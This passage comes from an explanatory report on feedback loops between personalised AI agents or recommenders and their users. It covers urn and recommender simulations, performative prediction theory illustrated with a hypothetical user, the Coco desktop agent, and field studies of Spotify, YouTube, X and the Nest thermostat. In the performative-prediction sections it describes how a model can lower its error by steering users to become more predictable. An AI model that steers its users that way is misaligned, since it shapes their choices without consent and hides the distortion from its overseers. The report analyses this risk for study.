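- for B: p(B) × λ(B) × p(A)

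The visiting probabilities appear in both lines and cancel, so the urn gains balls in proportion to the true crime rates. The filter also helped in 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, a commercial policing program. It kept the program's predictions around the correct split, though with a lot of noise, whereas without it they fluctuated wildly from run to run.

The filter needs no access to the program's inner workings, which would make it easy to add to an agent. But it works only if the agent sometimes chooses each task and knows how likely it was to do so. An agent that always works on the top-ranked task would have to discard everything it learned about that task, and it would have no records of the others. The filter is also wasteful. With a 90:10 split and equal rates it keeps only 18% of the records, and Mara doesn't give her agent many signals to begin with. (Methods that weight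 records instead of dropping them belong to the later discussion of separating the user's choices from the agent's influence.)

Newer work suggests that how such a loop develops depends on the system. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three policing systems in Baltimore. Racial bias grew in most scenarios and shrank in some, but the improvements may have been temporary. In each scenario that improved, one group received more patrols at the start but patrols were shifting toward another, so the system may have been passing through equality on its way to the opposite bias. A check on a user model could mislead in the same way if it took place while the model was passing through the right answer.

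### When the user's interests change too

The urn and policing models keep the facts fixed and distort only the records. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets the user's interests change. Recommender systems choose the songs, videos or products that people see. In the paper's model, the user has an interest score, μ, for each item and clicks on it, when shown, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). In the simulations, a click raises the score by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ.

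Suppose μ is 0.4 and δ is 0.01. The user clicks about 60% of the time, so the score rises by about 0.002 per showing on average. As the score rises, the user clicks more often, and the average increase approaches 0.01. Slight interests and slight dislikes therefore both tend to grow stronger.

Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user's interests have moved from their starting point as the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ across all items. They call interests strongly degenerate if this distance grows to infinity, and weakly degenerate if it eventually exceeds any limit but may shrink between peaks. For an item that the system keeps showing forever, weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires a maximum step size and that, far from the threshold, interest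 moves further away on average by at least some fixed amount per step.

The weak condition is so easy to meet that it has little practical meaning. Even an interest that nearly always returns to normal can satisfy it, because chance will eventually carry it past any limit. The simulations include such interests. Jiang and colleagues gave each item its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click lowered interest in about half of the items, as when someone tires of a song. They state that the strong result applies to every item, but it can't apply to these, because interest in them moves back towards zero on average. The simulations do show that a recommender can find the interests that reinforce themselves and then concentrate on them.

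At each of 5,000 steps in the basic simulation, each system chose five of 100 items to show. With every method except random choice, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five. The team also tested whether growing the pool of items would stop the degeneration.

| How the system chooses | Speed of degeneration, fixed pool | Pool growth that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
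| Optimal oracle: the items that gain most from a click | Fastest | None tested |
| Oracle: the items the user currently likes most | Second | None tested |
| Thompson sampling: learns from clicks, with some random variation | Third | In proportion to time |
| Upper confidence bound: learns from clicks, but tries every new item first | Fourth | With the square root of time |
| Random | Slowest | With the square root of time |

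The oracle has perfect information about the user's interests at every step, so its user model doesn't drift. In this simulation, it still changed those interests faster than the two systems that learned them from clicks. A more accurate user model therefore doesn't protect against induced change. Adding a little random noise to the oracle's choices sped up the change further, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the change.

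Jiang and colleagues recommend a steadily growing pool of items, which limits how often any one appears, and continuous random exploration, in which the system deliberately acts against its current best guess to learn. Mara's agent can hardly grow the pool, because she has a handful of duties and the agent can't invent more. It can explore, but *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), which used film and music data, suggests that people differ in how much novelty they can take before recommendations become less useful to them. An unimportant task at the top of Mara's queue would probably annoy her more than an unfamiliar song would.

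Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, asked whether ordinary fluctuations in the user's mood would break the loop. They found that random noise in interest doesn't prevent it if the noise averages out to zero, although in their simulations more noise made it slower. Occasional resets do limit it. If interest returns to its starting level with probability q at each step, its average growth stays below roughly

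average δ × (1/q − 1)

With their average δ of 0.005 and a 1% chance of a reset, the limit is about 0.5. Submitting the grant could be such a reset for Mara. It would stop the growth of her interest, but it would also make the agent's belief stale unless the agent noticed.

### Simulations with many users

The loop can lead people to worse choices even when their preferences never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) use "algorithmic confounding" to mean treating behaviour as evidence of preference without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, they simulated 100 users with fixed preferences, measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

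In Chaney and colleagues' simulations, recommendation systems that were trained once made users slightly too alike, but the effect faded. Systems that were retrained after every round made users increasingly alike without making them better off. Users who got less out of the recommendations had generally become more like their nearest neighbours, which suggests that people with unusual preferences are harmed more. However, the simulated users had to pick something in every round, whereas Mara can ignore her agent. Chaney and colleagues advise developers to record what a system recommended alongside what the user did, but the General User Model's stored observations don't include what the system recommended.

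Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, made such simulations more realistic. They used records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, retrained eight recommenders monthly for two simulated years, and varied how often users followed the recommendations. Each user's consumption became less varied over time, however often they followed the recommendations, although users who followed them more often generally had more varied consumption at the end of the two years.

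The recommender may not be responsible for much of that decline, since Barlacchi and colleagues report a similar decline at every adoption rate from zero to 100%. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from the things they had consumed most, so their own habits could have narrowed their choices. The increase in similarity between users depended on the dataset. As adoption went from zero to 100%, similarity more than doubled on the Amazon data with three of the recommenders, but rose by at most 15% on Last.fm.

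Users can also resist being influenced. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, showed mathematically that people who know content is influencing them can prevent or limit changes in their opinions by consuming less of it. Mara would find this harder with a background agent, because she would first have to notice its influence, and the agent keeps working when she pays it less attention. All of these results come from models and simulations, and evidence from systems that people use comes later.

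### Coco, an agent that could learn to stay silent

Coco, the desktop agent in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), faces the first of these distortions directly. It watches a person's screen and decides when to offer help. Its long-term beliefs come from the General User Model, and it learns when to offer help mostly from implicit feedback. It treats a decision to offer help as correct if the user engages with the suggestion and as wrong if the user rejects it.

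Shao and colleagues warn that Coco could learn to intervene less and less if it had only these signals to learn from. Each rejection teaches it to stay quiet in similar situations, and when it stays quiet, it gets no reactions that could show it was wrong. If Mara dismissed two badly timed offers of help with hiring, Coco might never offer to help with hiring again.

Shao and colleagues' remedy is to search the record afterwards for missed opportunities. The language model that monitors the screen reviews its past observations for signs that the user needed help while Coco was silent, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to another AI tool. It then marks the earlier silence as a mistake, writes a corrected decision, and uses the correction to update Coco's instructions or model weights. The search prompt requires at least three separate observations as evidence,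 and the need must have been foreseeable at the time. The prompt also includes the rule "Never infer a preference merely from silence." Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds possible needs, not confirmed preferences, and rely on the user's later reactions to correct it.

Ten people used Coco on their own computers for a week. The researchers tracked an approximate F1 score, which balances unwanted offers against missed ones:

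F1 = 2 × helpful / (2 × helpful + unwelcome + missed)

A thumbs-up counted as helpful, and a thumbs-down or dismissal as unwelcome. A direct request for help while Coco was silent counted as missed. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten participants scored zero because Coco had made them no helpful suggestions, and all six later received some.

Those six probably account for most of the improvement. If 0.199 is the first-day average, the other four participants must have averaged about 0.50 that day, close to the final average for the whole group. Coco seems to have overcome its initial silence, but the study provides less evidence that it kept improving after that.

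As Shao and colleagues point out, people often want help without asking for it, and the score doesn't count those cases as missed. With five helpful offers, five unwelcome ones and five requests, the score is 0.5. If the user stops asking, it rises to 0.67 even though Coco hasn't improved. The team reports no comparison group using a version that didn't adapt, and its separate benchmark tests removed parts of Coco's context but not the search for missed opportunities, so it isn't clear how much the search contributed.

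The search gives Coco evidence about things it never offered. If Mara opened a chatbot to write a job advert, Coco could learn that she wanted help with hiring. The search would still miss needs that never appear on the screen, and it doesn't address the other two distortions. One participant was studying new material when Coco suggested generating quiz questions. She took up the habit, and over the following days Coco became better at judging when to offer them, so it was learning from behaviour it had prompted. Shao and colleagues present this as a good example of an agent supporting someone's learning, and it may well be. They also caution that continual adaptation could reinforce undesirable habits or mistake a passing phase for a lasting one, and they recommend that users be able to inspect, correct and reset what the agent has learned.

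## Does repeated relearning correct the error or preserve it?

Whether weekly relearning eventually corrects an agent's mistakes about its user depends on how much of the new evidence reflects the agent's own earlier estimates. In the Pólya urn, all of it did, so relearning corrected nothing. Mara's behaviour probably reflects both what she wants and what the agent has shown her. A field of machine learning theory called performative prediction studies such mixtures.

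A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that people's reactions to economic forecasts would make the forecasts wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast would still come true after being published, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. But that forecast may be far from what would have happened without it.

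### A model that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought this idea into machine learning with the distribution map, D(θ). θ stands for the model's settings, which in the simplest case are a single number, such as the agent's estimate of how much of her time Mara wants to spend on grants. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use. Standard theory assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is in use.

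A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

Because θ appears in both places, a model can lower this risk by fitting the data better or by making the data easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. (Agents that plan to influence their users come up later.) Perdomo and colleagues then define two kinds of good model:

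- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with every model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on new data and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether it is optimal is harder, because the data don't show what would have happened under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

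Neither definition refers to what the user would have done unaided. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, whose bias depends on the forecast, shows why this matters. Suppose that without the agent, Mara would finish 60% of grant tasks and 40% of hiring tasks on the day they arrive. Each percentage point the agent's forecast is above or below 50% moves her same-day completion rate 0.3 points in the same direction. With these invented numbers, the coin formulas give the following results for grant tasks.

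| Model | Forecast | What then happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches her unaided behaviour | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Performatively stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Performatively optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Of the three models, the one that is right about Mara's unaided behaviour has the largest error. The optimal model's forecast is too high, but it has the smallest error because it pushes her behaviour further from 50%, which makes her behaviour more predictable.

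### When retraining converges

In each round of retraining, the developer or agent finds the model that best fits the data the previous model produced. Three quantities determine whether this process settles down:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data react. If two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.
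- Smoothness, β, limits how much the data affect the loss. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which that slope rises for each unit of distance from the best model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. After k rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the original distance. The proof works by showing that each round brings any two models closer together:

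1. Take two models, A and B, a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd.
2. Retrain A on its own data to get a new model, A′. At A′, the average loss on A's data has a slope of zero. On B's data, the slope at the same point is at most βεd.
3. On B's data, the slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance from the best model. B′, the model that retraining B produces, therefore lies within εβd/γ of A′.
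4. Each round thus multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, every starting point leads to the same model, and retraining no longer changes it.

For squared loss, (y − θ)², both β and γ equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. This means a one-point change in the agent's estimate must change the user's behaviour by less than one point.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is not met. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen if Mara's agent did all the grant work whenever it thought grants mattered. Mara would have none left to do, so the agent would conclude that she had lost interest and stop doing it. She would then have to do it all herself.

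### Illustration: a stale belief that fades slowly

This illustration uses squared loss and assumes unlimited data. Let m be the share of her time that Mara would give to grants unaided, θ the agent's estimate of that share, and e the agent's pull, a number between 0 and 1. The agent ranks and prepares work according to its estimate, which draws her towards it:

observed share = (1 − e)·m + e·θ

With squared loss, the best new estimate is the average of what the agent observed, so the observed share becomes the next θ. Subtracting m from both sides shows that each round multiplies the gap between the estimate and m by e. After k rounds, a fraction e^k of the gap remains. The estimate converges to m, so relearning eventually corrects the error.

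Correction may take a long time, though. Suppose m falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at the start of April and the agent relearns weekly. After four rounds, the estimate is 0.225 if the pull is 0.5, but still 0.46 if the pull is 0.9. Getting within 0.05 of the true value takes three weeks with a pull of 0.5 and 20 weeks with a pull of 0.9.

The agent also gets little warning that its belief about Mara is wrong. With a pull of e = 0.9, it expects a share of 0.6 in the first week of April and observes 0.56. Its forecast is off by only 0.04, although its belief is off by 0.4. In general, the forecast error is 1 − e times the error in the belief.

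These figures assume the agent relearns from only the latest week. Suppose instead that it keeps a log of 13 equally busy weeks from before the change and relearns from everything in it. The table compares its estimates after four weeks of April.

| Evidence used | No pull | Pull of 0.5 | Pull of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.46 |
| Whole log | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models that train on a growing pool of real and self-generated text. If a constant share r of the text added each round is real, the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^(−r). For Mara's agent, r corresponds to 1 − e, so a pull of e = 0.9 gives r = 0.1, and halving the error would eventually take about a thousand times as many rounds.

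Priorities can also change gradually. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that come partly from people's responses to the model and partly from an outside source that changes independently. The stable model therefore moves over time, and retraining has to keep up with it. The paper's upper limit on the total extra loss is proportional to the distance the stable model moves times 1/(1 − c), where c is the largest fraction of the error that can remain after a round. The same factor appears in Mara's case. If m falls by 0.01 a week, the estimate eventually trails it by 0.02 with a pull of 0.5 and by 0.1 with a pull of 0.9.

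Lee and Zrnic also simulated credit scoring, using data on 30,000 people and invented responses to the model. Giving the outside source more weight helped retraining when that source stayed fixed, but hurt it when the source jumped at random each round. An agent should therefore benefit most from evidence it hasn't influenced when the user's priorities are fairly steady.

### Illustration: an accurate model of the wrong priority

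Now suppose that Mara would give grants 0.2 of her time unaided, and that the agent adds to this by finding funding calls and drafting applications in proportion to its estimate:

observed share = 0.2 + 0.6·θ

If the agent starts with the correct estimate of 0.2, it observes 0.32. It relearns, does more grant work and observes 0.39, then 0.44, and eventually settles at 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.6 also settles at 0.5. The theorem's condition holds because a change in the estimate changes the next observation by 0.6 times as much, and this factor is less than 1. Retraining therefore converges, but it replaces a correct estimate with one that is 2.5 times as high.

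At that point the agent correctly predicts that Mara will spend half her time on grants. Comparing its forecasts with her behaviour would reveal no error, because the agent helped create the pattern it predicts.

More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem. With m = 0.5 and e = 0.6, the earlier formula for a pull also gives 0.2 + 0.6·θ. Someone who wants to spend half her time on grants and someone who wants to spend a fifth can therefore produce identical records, whatever the agent's estimate. The difference would appear only if the agent stopped acting on the matter. The first person would then stay at 0.5, and the second would return to 0.2 unless the agent's work had changed what she wanted. Setting the estimate to zero differs from stopping, because an agent with a pull would then draw its user away from grants.

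*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a model can pass every test of multicalibration, a very strict standard of accuracy, on the data it produces and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and multicalibrated if this also holds within many subgroups. Perdomo proved that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a multicalibrated model is also performatively stable, but it can still have the highest possible performative risk.

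If Mara were so compliant that her chance of working on a grant on a given day always equaled the agent's forecast, constant forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would all be perfectly calibrated, and none would reflect her priorities. The 50% forecast would have an average squared error of 0.25, the worst possible, compared with 0.09 for the 90% forecast. But on the data that the 50% forecast produces, no other forecast has a lower average error.

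Good predictive accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a user model matches the user's unaided priorities. Poor accuracy is more informative, since a persistent forecast error in either illustration means the estimate hasn't settled.

### Users who respond slowly

Using the distribution map means assuming that people respond to a model at once, and in the same way whenever it is in use. Mara's habits would probably take longer to change. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next round's data depend on both the current model and the previous round's data. Retraining then has to reach a stable pair, a model and a data distribution that each leave the other unchanged.

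Their condition for convergence is stricter:

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

Here ε limits the response to both past data and the model. For squared loss, it must be below one half instead of below one. Brown and colleagues show why with an example in which the next outcome is 1 + ε(previous outcome + forecast). Each round multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε, so the gap grows if ε is above one half.

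In another of the paper's examples, only a fixed fraction of behaviour adapts in each round. Suppose a quarter of Mara's behaviour adapts each week in the case where the agent adds grant work. The estimate still settles at 0.5, even though this case doesn't meet the stricter condition, which is sufficient but not always necessary. But 90% of the distance to 0.5 now remains after each week, compared with 60% before. An agent that started at 0.2 would observe only 0.23 after a week, so a one-week trial would show a tenth of the agent's eventual effect.

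Brown and colleagues also considered waiting for behaviour to settle before each retraining. In their simulated loan market, this meant fewer retrainings but didn't reach the stable pair any sooner. Unless people responded very strongly, the models became highly accurate well before they stopped changing. An agent that waited would also use a stale belief for longer.

### Recovering the user's own signal

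Hardt's results are more optimistic. They assume that part of the outcome never depends on the model, and call this part the stable signal. In the simplest version, with s for the signal and b for the strength of the model's influence:

observed share = s + b·θ

Both of Mara's illustrations have this form, and when b is below 1, the estimate settles at s/(1 − b) with repeated retraining. Two rounds are enough to calculate b and s. When the agent adds grant work, its estimates go from 0.2 to 0.32 to 0.392. The second change is 0.6 times the first, so b is 0.6, and s is 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2.

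The agent would still need to know whether s is the unaided share, as it is here, or (1 − e) times that share, as it is with a pull. The method also requires Mara's priorities to stay the same. If s rose from 0.2 to 0.25 between the two rounds, the last estimate would be 0.442. The agent would then calculate that b is about 1.02 and s is about 0.12, less than half its new value. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when the environment changes over time, which is when a background agent would most need it. The results are also wrong when Mara's habits adapt slowly. If a quarter of her behaviour adapts each week, the method gives 0.9 for b and 0.05 for s.

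The paper's main results concern strong influence, where b can exceed 1 and ordinary retraining diverges. Hardt proved that penalising large predictions, or rescaling them to a fixed overall size after each round, makes the model converge to the direction of the stable signal. This process preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. If clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated training eventually ranks items by quality.

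That might be enough for sorting a queue, but with a 90:10 split, each round can leave up to 90% of the error in place. The ranking can also be wrong if the agent influences some tasks more than others. Suppose Mara's own signal is 0.3 for hiring and 0.2 for grants, but the agent is much better at drafting applications than at helping with interviews, so b is 0.2 for hiring and 0.6 for grants. Retraining would settle at 0.375 for hiring and 0.5 for grants, and the agent would put grants first.

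### Choosing at random among past models

When a model's influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist, and researchers know of no efficient general method for finding one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by keeping every retrained model and choosing one at random each time. They proved that this mixture is approximately stable, and becomes more so with time, however people respond to it. The proof requires a learning method with "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss is no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight.

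Farina and Perdomo's approach solves the example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1. It retrains on the whole history instead of the latest round, which produces a series of models close to one half, the optimal answer. They also extended the result to cases where behaviour depends on every model people have encountered so far.

For one user, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With squared loss and outcomes between 0 and 1, it keeps the mixture's expected error after T rounds within (ln T + 1)/T of the best single model's. After six months of weekly rounds with one observation each (T = 26), that margin is still 0.16, which is large given that always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25.

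Comparison with a single model is also a weak test when priorities change. If Mara wanted grants first for three months and hiring first for the next three, the best single model would be a compromise that suited neither period. Choosing a model at random could also bring back January's beliefs in June. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can still have the highest possible performative risk, so the mixture can still be inaccurate.

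### One user and little evidence

The main convergence theorems assume that a model can observe its whole data distribution in every round. A bank with thousands of loan applicants comes close to this, but an agent might see Mara complete only 20 tasks in a week. Chance alone would move the observed share by about 0.11 in a typical week, nearly three times the 0.04 difference that was the only sign of April's change when the pull was 0.9. With a pull of e, the visible error is the real error multiplied by 1 − e, so detecting it takes roughly 1/(1 − e)² times as many observations, or 100 times as many when the pull is 0.9.

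Sparse data also make the estimate unsteady, because chance variation in one week affects behaviour the next. If Mara's unaided share stayed at 0.2, weekly estimates from 20 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 with no pull and 0.19 with a pull of 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues have a version of their theorem for limited samples, but the number of observations it requires grows exponentially with the number of features in the data. With ten features, it can easily run into billions per round.

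Many user models don't fit the theory. An agent that keeps text notes has no obvious measure of distance between two sets of notes, and a language model that rewrites them isn't minimising a strongly convex loss. Even for numerical models, Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists or to determine how sensitive it is. An agent with a single user can't find out by trying two models on comparable groups.

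Sorting a queue also breaks the sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in an estimate can swap the top two tasks and greatly change what the user does. Farina and Perdomo describe a similar jump in Wisconsin's public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

In a queue, such a jump can make a stale belief permanent. Suppose that Mara has only grants and hiring to deal with, and that whichever is at the top gets an extra 0.2 of her time. In January her unaided share for grants is 0.6, so the agent observes 0.8 and puts grants first. In April her unaided share falls to 0.4, so hiring should come first. But because grants are still at the top, the agent observes 0.6 that week and every week after, and leaves them there. If hiring had been at the top, the agent would have observed 0.2 for grants and left hiring there, so both orders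 are stable. With grants at the top, the agent would switch only if Mara's unaided share for them fell below 0.3.

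## Have feedback loops been observed in systems people use?

Models of feedback loops show how an agent could be misled, but not how strong the effects are in practice. Researchers have looked for these effects in film and podcast recommendations, video sites, social media and a thermostat. Between them, the studies measure whether people consume a narrower range of things, whether their opinions or tastes change, and whether the system misjudges what they want. Misjudgment is drift, and changed tastes may be induced change, but narrower consumption may be neither, since people also narrow their choices as they find out what they like.

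### Narrower consumption

MovieLens is a website where people rate films and get recommendations. Nguyen (2014) used its records to see whether people's choices narrowed over time. The study left out each user's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, then split the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. It used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films were, and compared people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had never taken any.

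On MovieLens, the films people rated became more alike over time, and so did the recommendations. But the range of films rated narrowed less among people who took the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Nguyen, Hui and their co-authors call the narrowing of the recommendations slight in the abstract of their full paper. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar offer an explanation based on simulations, in which people's choices grow more similar even without a recommender. If so, a simple before-and-after comparison would make MovieLens appear to cause narrowing that it was reducing. However, users chose whether to take recommendations, so people with broad tastes may have found more of them worth taking.

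*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, found the opposite effect in a randomised experiment on Spotify. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2019 and included 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never listened to a podcast on Spotify. Each subscriber saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. One group's suggestions were chosen by an algorithm using each person's music history, while the other group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

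Personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed per person by 29%. It also made listening less varied, which the team measured with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s · ln(s)

Entropy here measures how widely a person's listening is spread across podcast categories. It is zero if everything falls into one category and rises as listening spreads out. Among people who would have listened to podcasts whether or not their suggestions were personalised, personalisation lowered average entropy by about 11%. People in the personalised group also listened to more podcasts that they had found elsewhere in the app, so the suggestions seem to have affected what they looked for themselves. These effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared.

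That is encouraging, because an influence that fades can be detected by removing it. But Spotify calculated the suggestions before the experiment and never updated them. It also hid the row as soon as someone had played or followed a podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore measured the effect of only one of the two or more rounds of personalisation that a feedback loop needs.

YouTube's recommendations may even steer people away from extreme videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right content. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations,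 for example by always clicking the top one.

On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person's real viewing history. The baseline difference in the team's regression was between 0.016 and 0.047, depending on the clicking rule, and the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The difference was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret it as the user's own preference. But these people had been using YouTube with its recommendations, so their histories don't show what they would have watched without them.

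### Changed opinions

What people click on can change without their opinions changing. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Some participants saw recommendations in which three of the four leaned the same way as the previous video, while others saw four split evenly between the two sides.

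Compared with the even split, the slanted recommendations raised liberal videos' share of what liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered their share of what conservatives chose by 12. Choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the mix of videos on offer could explain the change by itself.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. The team measured them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first three experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos, and sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than those that stayed the same. A system that inferred people's opinions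 from their clicks would therefore have recorded a change that mostly didn't appear in the surveys.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithmic feed selected and ordered posts for each user, including posts from accounts they didn't follow. The chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, so the team could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

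The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. Positive numbers mean more use of X or more conservative views, except in the row on partisanship and hostility.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
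| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had small but statistically significant effects on every measure except the one in the last row. Switching it off had no significant effect on any measure and did not reverse the shift in opinions. If switching it off had fully undone the effect of switching it on, the combined measure would have fallen by 0.12. The reported result implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a fall of that size.

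This doesn't prove that the change is permanent in the people who changed, because the two tests involved different users and nobody had the algorithm switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't alter the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control.

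They also found a mechanism that could make the effect last. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. In a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for these users than for people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

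So an agent might not discover Mara's unaided priorities just by stopping its work on grants. Suppose she subscribed to several funding newsletters because the agent kept finding promising calls. The newsletters would keep arriving after it stopped, and she would keep opening some of them, so her behaviour would look like a free choice. This may also explain the contrast with Spotify, since posts from followed accounts arrive automatically while a podcast needs someone to press play.

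The X experiment is better evidence that the feed influences users than that the system's beliefs about them reinforce themselves. The algorithm showed more conservative content to Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, so part of the change reflects a general tilt in the feed rather than the system's beliefs about each person. The type of content also matters, since moving hostile political posts up or down the feed in a separate experiment on X affected how people felt about the other party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the second experiment took place during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects.

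### Systems that misjudge their users

The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, resembles a background agent more closely than a media feed does. It learned a heating and cooling schedule from the changes its owners made, then adjusted the temperature without being asked. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, most of whom had owned the thermostat for one to nine months. Ten also kept a diary for three weeks.

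The Nest thermostat often treated temporary changes as routines. One man was happy with his Nest in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had visited and disliked the heat, so he turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest began doing so every day. Nine participants said the thermostat had remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the learning didn't work well.

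Owners did correct the Nest at first, checking the schedule for odd entries and deleting them. One erased everything and started again, then limited himself to three adjustments a day so that the Nest would have less to memorise. This may have produced a tidier schedule, but it also left the thermostat with less evidence of what he wanted. Later, after he deleted some temporary changes, it seemed to stop learning, and he assumed this was his fault. Another owner suspected he had taught the Nest not to switch to its energy-saving mode by telling it too often that he was at home. Months later he blamed its position in the house instead. Neither man could tell what the thermostat had learned from his corrections.

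Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark an action as an exception that the system shouldn't learn from. They point out that people may not recognise an exception until later. When Mara starts spending more time on hiring, she too may not know whether the change will last a week or the rest of the year.

The corrections didn't last. For *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi interviewed 15 people from nine of the same households 12 to 21 months after they had installed the device. Many had not looked at their schedule or energy history for more than six months, and only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four of the nine households discovered that the thermostat wasn't working as they had thought. One couple's had been cooling their empty house at weekends. Another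 couple believed that theirs knew what temperature they liked at each time of day, but one of their two devices had no schedule.

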